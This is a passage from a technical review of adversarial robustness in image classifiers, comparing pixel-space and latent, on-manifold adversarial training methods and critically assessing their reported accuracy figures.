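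Their simplest example uses the two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Suppose a classifier measures the length of a vector from only 490 of its 500 coordinates. It can still classify nearly every random point correctly. But an attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and enlarge the ten ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere. For a typical point, this is a move of about 0.7. The classifier's output stays the same even though the true class has changed, because the 490 coordinates it uses have not changed.

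In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made such examples from MNIST digits. For each digit, their algorithm shifted, rotated and resized training images of other classes, found one that closely resembled the digit, and changed the digit's pixels to match it as far as the perturbation limit allowed. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand under the same limit. Forty people then labelled the results, and an image counted as changed if at least 70% of its viewers agreed on a new digit.

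The table also gives the share of changed images on which two networks' labels matched people's. The robust network was trained against PGD with a budget of 0.3, so the changes of 0.4 were larger than those it was trained to resist.

| Pixel budget | Changed class, automatic | Changed class, by hand | Undefended network agrees | Robust network agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% | 33% | 0% |
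| 0.4 | 37% | 88% | 51% | 16% |

The robust network agreed with people less often than the undefended one at both budgets. But the samples were small, and in the 2019 paper the undefended network also agreed with people on none of the L-infinity images. The evidence that robust training reduces agreement under this norm therefore comes mainly from the later experiments.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On 100 automatically made images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label even when the change makes people see another digit.

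A larger ε can make this problem worse. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that turns image $x$ into a recognisable image of another class. If a classifier assigns the class of $x$ to every image within ε of $x$, and ε is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, then it must misclassify that nearest image of another class. Since $\varepsilon^*$ varies between images, each increase in ε makes it exceed $\varepsilon^*$ for more of them. But if ε is reduced, larger changes that preserve the true class may alter the classifier's prediction.

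Tramèr and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets matched human labels less often on the invariance-based examples. Even some trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network, so the effect begins well before the budget is large enough to change many digits.

These networks can still score well on the ordinary test set because it contains few images that would expose the problem. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, which makes some crude features unusually reliable. The number of bright pixels, for example, helps identify an 8 in MNIST but would be much less useful for handwriting in general. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the training digits, the networks agreed with people more often, though those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

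Attacked colour photographs can also stop fitting their original labels, even though the budgets used for them are about a tenth of those used for MNIST. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from a small human study that about 10% of CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 no longer fit their original label. The best network on the leaderboard fails on about 26% of attacked images. If all the invalid images were among those failures, they would account for nearly four in ten of the failures.

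The attacked images in that study came from a robust network, which probably matters because attacks on such networks tend to add visible features of another class. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) shows that small changes found with robust networks can strongly disrupt people's judgements of natural photographs.

Raising the pixel budget is not a practical way to cover latent attacks. Covering even a one-pixel shift of a sharp edge could require a budget of 255/255, but Tramèr and colleagues cite work on CIFAR-10 in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about the class.

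## Training experiments that add on-manifold examples

If adversarially trained classifiers fail on latent attacks because their training never includes images from these attacks, adding such images should reduce the failures. Several groups have tried this. It removed nearly all the failures on handwritten digits, but results on colour images varied. Most failures remained on On-Manifold ImageNet and in one study of CIFAR-10, while another group reported removing most of them on images of scenes and faces.

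### Training on latent attacks alone

On-manifold adversarial training (OM-AT) has the same structure as the standard method, but the inner search changes the latent code instead of the pixels:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty \le \eta} L(f_\theta(G(w_i+\lambda)),\,y_i)$$

Lin and colleagues tested it on On-Manifold ImageNet, where every image has a known code $w_i$. They used the same architecture and optimiser as for their pixel-trained networks and approximated the inner maximum with one or five latent steps. The last column of the table shows accuracy under the latent attack divided by clean accuracy, which is the share of correct answers that remain correct under the attack.

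| Training method | Clean | PGD-50 | OM-PGD-50 | Correct answers surviving OM-PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% | 10% |
| OM-AT, one step | 80.77% | 0.03% | 20.19% | 25% |
| OM-AT, five steps | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% | 35% |
| DMAT (both attacks) | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% | 26% |
| TRADES | 69.88% | 46.06% | 8.92% | 13% |
| DMAT with TRADES | 73.17% | 42.57% | 26.82% | 37% |

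Five-step OM-AT reached nearly four times the latent accuracy of standard adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was higher than the 74.72% from normal training. This supports the diagnosis that standard adversarial training lacks on-manifold examples. But the network had almost no resistance to PGD-50, because it had never trained on perturbations that move images off the generator's manifold.

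It also still lost about two thirds of its correct answers under the latent attack. Adversarial training rarely removes all the failures it targets, and the pixel-trained network, for example, lost nearly half of its correct answers to PGD-50. The two attacks' budgets are not comparable, so these shares don't show that latent failures are harder to repair.

Several things could explain why so many failures remained. The search during training may have been too weak, since going from one step to five raised latent accuracy by 7 points. The network may also have learned to resist attacks on its training images but not on new ones. Measuring its accuracy on attacked training images would show whether this happened. Finally, the attack may have changed the true class of some test images, in which case no training could make their original labels correct. If such changes had been common during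 training, the wrong labels would probably have lowered clean accuracy, but it rose.

The one-step version had the higher clean accuracy and the lower latent accuracy, so here too the two did not rise together.

### Training on both kinds of attack

Lin and colleagues then combined the two objectives in Dual Manifold Adversarial Training (DMAT), which adds up the two worst-case losses:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(G(w_i)+\delta),\,y_i) \;+\; \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty \le \eta} L(f_\theta(G(w_i+\lambda)),\,y_i)\Big]$$

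For each batch, the algorithm makes one set of images with five steps of PGD and another with five steps of OM-PGD, and the network trains on both.

Compared with standard adversarial training, DMAT raised clean accuracy by almost 5 points and latent accuracy by 13, but lowered accuracy under PGD-50 by 1 point. The drop was 2 points when Lin and colleagues counted an image as correct only if the network withstood all three of their pixel attacks. Most of the standard network's latent failures therefore did not result from a conflict with pixel robustness, since a network can avoid some of them and stay almost as robust to pixel changes.

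Robustness to latent attacks conflicts somewhat with robustness to pixel attacks. DMAT's latent accuracy was 7 points lower than five-step OM-AT's. Combining DMAT with TRADES, by penalising changes in the prediction under both kinds of attack, nearly closed that gap but left pixel accuracy 3.5 points lower than with TRADES alone. Even the combined network lost 63% of its correct answers under the latent attack.

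### Attacks that neither method trained on

Changes made without the generator are a stronger test of latent training. Lin and colleagues used attacks that each optimise one kind of distortion, such as fog, warping (elastic) or striped noise (Gabor), on both the generated images and the original photographs. Each arrow points from standard adversarial training to DMAT.

| Attack | Generated images | Original photographs |
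|---|---|---|
| None | 73.31% → 77.96% | 71.08% → 74.72% |
| PGD-50 | 38.88% → 37.86% | 37.32% → 34.63% |
| Fog | 19.76% → 31.78% | 23.28% → 36.25% |
| Snow | 46.39% → 51.19% | 45.88% → 50.56% |
| Elastic | 50.32% → 56.09% | 46.72% → 54.14% |
| Gabor | 50.43% → 51.61% | 46.17% → 45.39% |
| JPEG | 10.23% → 14.31% | 9.00% → 13.29% |
| L2 | 41.98% → 51.36% | 39.72% → 48.42% |

The table omits an L1 attack because the paper lists the same L1 accuracies for photographs and generated images on all four defended networks, which is probably a copying error.

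Part of each gain comes from DMAT's higher clean accuracy. On the generated images, the share of correct classifications that remained correct rose from 27% to 41% under fog and from 57% to 66% under the L2 attack, but fell from 69% to 66% under Gabor noise. Five-step OM-AT on its own beat standard adversarial training on fog, with 22.39% accuracy, but did worse on all the other distortions. This fits the earlier finding that pixel training leaves networks relatively weak at low frequencies, where fog has most of its effect.

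The size of the fog gain is uncertain. Lin and colleagues measured 18.14% accuracy under fog with TRADES, but Lau, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses*, measured 26.86% after training TRADES on the same dataset with the same penalty weight. Since two runs of one method can differ by almost 9 points, differences between runs may explain part of a 12-point gain between single networks.

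### Why joint training worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10

Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on both kinds of attack, using latent attacks through their conditional VAE.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Pixel PGD | Latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Latent only | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| MNIST | Joint | 98.45% | 95.70% | 96.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent only | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
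| CIFAR-10 | Joint | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

Pixel training alone gave 15.53% latent accuracy on MNIST, and joint training raised this to 96.03% with almost no drawback. On CIFAR-10, joint training raised latent accuracy from 8.51% to 28.54%, but most of the failures remained.

One reason is that CIFAR-10 is harder to defend against any attack. Pixel training reached about 95% accuracy under pixel PGD on MNIST and about 50% on CIFAR-10, and the VAE does not contribute to that difference. MNIST networks also make far fewer errors on clean images, so an attacker has fewer mistakes to find.

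The number of latent dimensions probably also matters. The MNIST decoder takes a ten-number code and the label, so it can produce only a ten-dimensional family of shapes for each digit. Training on 60,000 digits, with a fresh attack on each batch, can cover much of that family. The CIFAR-10 code has 128 numbers, which leaves many more directions for a new attack.

The VAE's blur is probably part of the problem too. Latent training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.80% to 78.93%, but raised it on On-Manifold ImageNet, where the training and test images came from the same generator. If the blur removes the details that identify an object, training cannot recover them. The jointly trained network reached only 42.87% accuracy even against a single-step latent attack.

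If blur is the main cause, a better generator should raise latent accuracy at the same pixel distance. If the dimension is the main cause, more training data should help.

### Pairs of generated images

The experiments so far limit how far the latent code can move. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, a method first released in 2017, instead limit the pixel distance between two generated images. Their attack looks for two codes whose images are close but receive very different answers:

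$$\max_{z,\,z'} L\big(f(G(z)),\,f(G(z'))\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \|G(z)-G(z')\|_2 \le 2r+2\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the L2 size of the pixel attack to defend against, and $r$ is the largest distance from a real image to the generator's surface. The limit comes from the triangle inequality. Suppose $x$ is a real image and $x'$ is an altered copy within ε of it. The nearest generated image to $x$ is at most $r$ away, and the nearest to $x'$ is at most $r+\varepsilon$ away, so the two generated images are at most $2r+2\varepsilon$ apart.

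Jalal and colleagues infer that a classifier with no bad pairs on the generator's surface has no adversarial examples near real images. This holds if the classifier first replaces every input with the nearest generated image. A classifier that receives $x'$ directly can give it any label, regardless of how it classifies images on the surface. For example, Lin and colleagues' OM-AT networks resisted some latent attacks but almost no pixel attacks.

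The defence Defense-GAN replaces each input image with its projection onto a generator's surface. Its designers reported 96% accuracy on attacked MNIST digits, and a later attack reduced that to 55%. Jalal and colleagues reduced it to 3% with a one-sided version of the latent search, which starts from a given test digit. Projection therefore helps little when the classifier makes errors on the generator's surface close to the original image.

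They began with an MNIST network that was already adversarially trained against L2 changes of up to 1.5. They found 50 pairs, took one small gradient step to make the network's answers agree within each pair, and then ran five more epochs of ordinary adversarial training. They repeated this about ten times.

| Pixel attack (PGD, 40 steps) | Standard adversarial training | TRADES | With latent pairs |
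|---|---|---|---|
| L2 length 1.5 | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| L2 length 2.5 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |

These results measure pixel robustness on real test digits, so they don't show whether training repairs large on-manifold failures. The pairs are close in pixels by design, and they mainly add new places to test the network. Jalal and colleagues say this is probably why the pairs help, since standard training had reached 100% robust accuracy on the training digits but levelled off at about 90% on test digits.

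The accuracy figures need a further check with an attack that doesn't use gradients. Raising the attack's length from 1.5 to 2.5, well beyond the training radius, lowered accuracy by only 1 point, which can happen when PGD fails to find errors that exist. There was also very little latent training, about ten gradient steps on 500 pairs in total. Jalal and colleagues suggest that each step moves the network to a point from which ordinary training finds a better solution. If so, a small random change to the weights might work as well.

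They also applied the method to a CelebA classifier that labels faces as male or female. The share of valid pairs that received different labels fell from 57% before training to 22% afterwards. The 22% is hard to interpret as an error rate, because even a perfect classifier would have such pairs. A generator can change one face gradually into another, so any classifier that uses both labels must switch somewhere along the way, and an attacker who may choose both images can always find a pair on either side of the switch. The average KL divergence between the two outputs is more informative. It fell from 2.47 to 0.08, which means the network became less confident near the boundary.

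### Changing the code and the pixels together

DMAT trains on latent changes and pixel changes separately, so it never sees an image with both. Zhang and colleagues' constructed example, in which only a diagonal move reaches the error, shows why this could leave a gap. Lau and colleagues close it with a joint attack:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\ \|\lambda\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(G(G^{-1}(x)+\lambda)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

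The generator is a normalizing flow, a network built entirely from invertible steps, so $G^{-1}(x)$ gives an exact code for any photograph $x$. The full method, Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training (IJSAT), also blends pairs of training images and runs the attack on the blend. The table gives results on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
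| Standard, 8/255 | 84.15% | 49.85% | 44.71% | 45.71% |
| Standard, 16/255 | 68.91% | 52.78% | 47.32% | 47.95% |
| TRADES | 82.86% | 53.88% | 48.87% | 48.27% |
| DMAT, GAN | 82.77% | 45.01% | 34.08% | 36.78% |
| Joint attack, GAN | 76.43% | 47.04% | 43.10% | 43.82% |
| Joint attack, flow | 82.75% | 53.15% | 47.47% | 47.10% |
| IJSAT | 83.16% | 53.68% | 47.58% | 47.43% |

Replacing the GAN with a flow raised clean accuracy by 6 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 4. DMAT lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by more than 10 points here, although it had barely reduced pixel robustness on On-Manifold ImageNet. Lau and colleagues attribute this to the GAN's inexact reconstructions of the photographs. A larger pixel budget does not fully explain the joint attack's benefit, since standard training at 16/255 reached similar robustness but lost 15 points of clean accuracy.

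Lau and colleagues say that an invertible generator guarantees exact manifold information, which is true in the sense that every photograph has a code. But a flow's code has as many numbers as the image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10, so every array of static also has a code, and the "manifold" is all of pixel space. The latent budget therefore doesn't confine the attacker to a lower-dimensional surface, though it still changes which images the attacker can reach, and the results may well look more natural than pixel noise.

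The latent part of the attack also seems weak on CIFAR-10. It lowered the standard network's accuracy by only 4 points more than PGD-20 did, and TRADES, which uses no latent training, resisted it best. The paper gives the latent budget as 0.02 in one place and 0.002 in another. With either budget, the CIFAR-10 results provide little evidence about large moves along the manifold.

For On-Manifold ImageNet, the attack used the existing StyleGAN codes. IJSAT reached 73.72% accuracy on clean images, 50.85% under the pixel attack PGD-50 and 23.92% under the latent attack OM-PGD-50. Its PGD-50 accuracy is 12 points higher than that of standard adversarial training. Its OM-PGD-50 accuracy is higher than DMAT's 20.53%, but lower than that of both five-step OM-AT and DMAT with TRADES, which Lau and colleagues leave out of their comparison. The latent attack still made the network misclassify two thirds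 of the images it had classified correctly.

Latent training without pixel changes can improve clean accuracy on photographs if the generator is good enough. Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, reached 96.6% on CIFAR-10 using a flow. In Lau and colleagues' comparison, normal training reached 95.2%, latent training through a VAE-GAN 94.2%, and random latent changes through a flow 96.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from varying the images rather than from the adversarial search.

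### Sampling codes instead of inverting photographs

In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) sample StyleGAN codes at random instead of using inversion. They adjust the style and noise variables until the classifier mislabels the image, then train on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. They alter a few neighbouring layers at a time, so that the changes range from coarse to fine, and discard any examples that take more than ten steps, since these tend to look unrealistic.

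The table compares this with two methods that use no generator, on a scene classification task with ten classes. Perceptual adversarial training limits how much the altered image can differ from the original, as measured by a neural network.

| Attack | Generative adversarial training | PGD training | Perceptual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 81.2% | 72.4% |
| Latent (StyleGAN) | 78.4% | 6.3% | 18.3% |
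| PGD | 39.4% | 56.7% | 40.1% |
| Spatial | 47.8% | 5.1% | 46.3% |
| Recolouring | 52.3% | 37.9% | 42.5% |
| Perceptual | 28.9% | 2.8% | 30.1% |

The retrained network reached 78.4% accuracy under the latent attack, and its clean accuracy rose slightly from the original network's 88.9%. This looks like a much more complete fix than Lin and colleagues achieved. People also confirmed the class of about 99% of images from this kind of attack. But the attack may have been easier to resist, since it stops as soon as the network fails and the training examples needed at most ten small steps. The retrained network may also have been tested on a fixed set of images selected because they fooled the original network, which would be much easier than facing a new attack. The original network's score of exactly 0.0% is consistent with such a test.

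The 39.4% accuracy under PGD is surprising because the network never trained on pixel attacks, and Lin and colleagues' network scored only 0.25% after OM-AT. StyleGAN's noise variables may explain some of the difference, because changing them alters fine detail across the image, somewhat as a pixel attack does. A weaker PGD test could also explain it.

Poursaeed and colleagues also trained networks on images from Song and colleagues' GAN attack. On MNIST, accuracy on such images rose from 12.8% to 84.5%, with similar gains on house numbers and faces, but clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points. They suspect Song and colleagues' search, which needs two classifiers to disagree, lowers the quality of the images. Training can reduce these failures too, but whether it raises or lowers clean accuracy seems to depend on the images.

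### Choosing pixel attacks by their direction

Yi, Lai and Li (2026), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, use the manifold without generating new images. Their 2024 method, TART, makes an ordinary pixel attack for each training image and measures how much of the attack lies in the manifold's tangent space, which is obtained from an autoencoder. In each batch, TART trains on the half of the attacks with the largest tangential part and uses the clean images for the other half.

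On CIFAR-10, TART raised clean accuracy from 81.53% to 83.47% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.89% to 36.58%. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 49.94% to 53.19% and robust accuracy stayed about the same.

Training on half as many attacked images could raise clean accuracy by itself, so the comparison with standard training does not isolate the effect of attack direction. Yi and colleagues isolated it better in a simulation with points on half of a sphere in a space of 100 to 400 dimensions, where the tangent space is known. They compared TART with a reversed version that kept the attacks with the smallest tangential part, using the same number of clean points for both. TART had higher clean and robust accuracy in every setting. In one of the easier settings, clean accuracy was 95.3% with TART and 91.9% with the reversed version, and robust accuracy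 was 63.1% and 57.5%.

At least in the simulation, then, attacks that move mostly off the manifold are less useful to train on. TART shows that manifold information can reduce the accuracy lost to pixel training. Whether the network withstands larger changes remains unknown, because every attack in TART stays inside the pixel budget and Yi and colleagues do not test latent attacks.

### A detector of AI-generated images

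In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) applied on-manifold training to detectors that tell real photographs from images made by Stable Diffusion 1.4. Such detectors often fail on images from other generators. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the detectors rely on patterns tied to the random noise from which the diffusion model starts.

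To find images that exploit this, they kept the prompt fixed and adjusted only the starting noise until the detector classified the image as real. They made 6,000 such images, labelled them as generated and added them to the training set. The detector combined CLIP, a large pretrained image model, with a linear classifier. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the original weights.

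| Extra training images | Average accuracy over eight generators |
|---|---|
| None | 79.19% |
| Pixel attacks, nine versions | 81.76–83.49% |
| Latent attacks | 94.63% |

The detector's accuracy improved most on images from generators unlike Stable Diffusion. On BigGAN's images, for instance, it rose from 57.53% to 97.34%. The latent attack's success rate against the detector fell from 75% to 25%.

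The pixel-trained detectors used the same LoRA settings, so LoRA alone can't explain the difference. But the latent images helped much less with other kinds of fine-tuning. Training only the linear classifier gave 84.07%, and training all the weights gave 84.98%, barely better than pixel attacks with LoRA. A ResNet-50 gained 4 points on average but lost 15 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself. On Chameleon, a collection of AI images from the internet, the best detector still missed about two thirds of the fakes. Fine-tuning on 6,000 ordinary Stable Diffusion images would show how much of the gain came from the adversarial search.

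The task also avoids the main difficulty with latent attacks on object classifiers, which is that changing the noise can change the correct label. Everything the generator produces is a generated image, so the label stays correct however much the noise changes, and people don't have to check it. The generator's surface is also exactly the set of images that the detector has to recognise, whereas an object classifier has to work on photographs, which lie off that surface. The result shows that latent examples can teach a network something that pixel examples do not, but it doesn't show how much they would help an ImageNet classifier.

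Some newer work on object classifiers combines latent changes with a pixel limit to develop attacks. Shaar and colleagues, for example, use the combination to make attacks that transfer between networks, but do not train a defence on it.

### What the training costs

Most of these methods need a code for every training image. Lin and colleagues had to invert a StyleGAN for 76,680 images, and Poursaeed and colleagues call this step computationally prohibitive for large datasets. Sampling codes or using a flow avoids this step, but a sampled image's label is only as reliable as the generator. Yüksel and colleagues say that the need for accurate encoding and decoding had limited earlier latent training to pilot studies on small datasets.

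Every step of the inner search must then pass gradients through the generator as well as the classifier. This takes the most compute with diffusion models, which run a large network many times per image.

*Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) describes standard adversarial training as computationally prohibitive for detectors that run each image through a diffusion model. Zhou and colleagues reduced the computation by making their 6,000 images once, against a fixed detector, instead of making new ones for every batch.

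TART needs less compute, taking 1.24 times as long as standard adversarial training, because it computes the tangent spaces in advance. Storing a full projection matrix for each CIFAR-10 training image would take about 1.9 terabytes, so Yi and colleagues store two much smaller matrices per image. These matrices apply only to the original images, so training can't use random crops and flips.

Training with a flawed generator can also reduce accuracy on real images. When Jalal and colleagues used too many latent pairs, the network fitted the generator's artefacts, and its accuracy on real digits could fall to chance.

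Even a good generator provides training examples only of the changes it can make. Poursaeed and colleagues' network reached 47.8% accuracy under spatial distortions and 52.3% under recolouring, while networks trained specifically on those changes reached 66.0% and 60.7%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses generative networks more narrowly, to learn a natural kind of variation already present in the data. Lin and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues each attacked their networks through the same generator they had used for training, so some of the robustness they measured may be specific to that generator. Training through a StyleGAN and then attacking through a diffusion model would show how much of the robustness carries over to a different generator.
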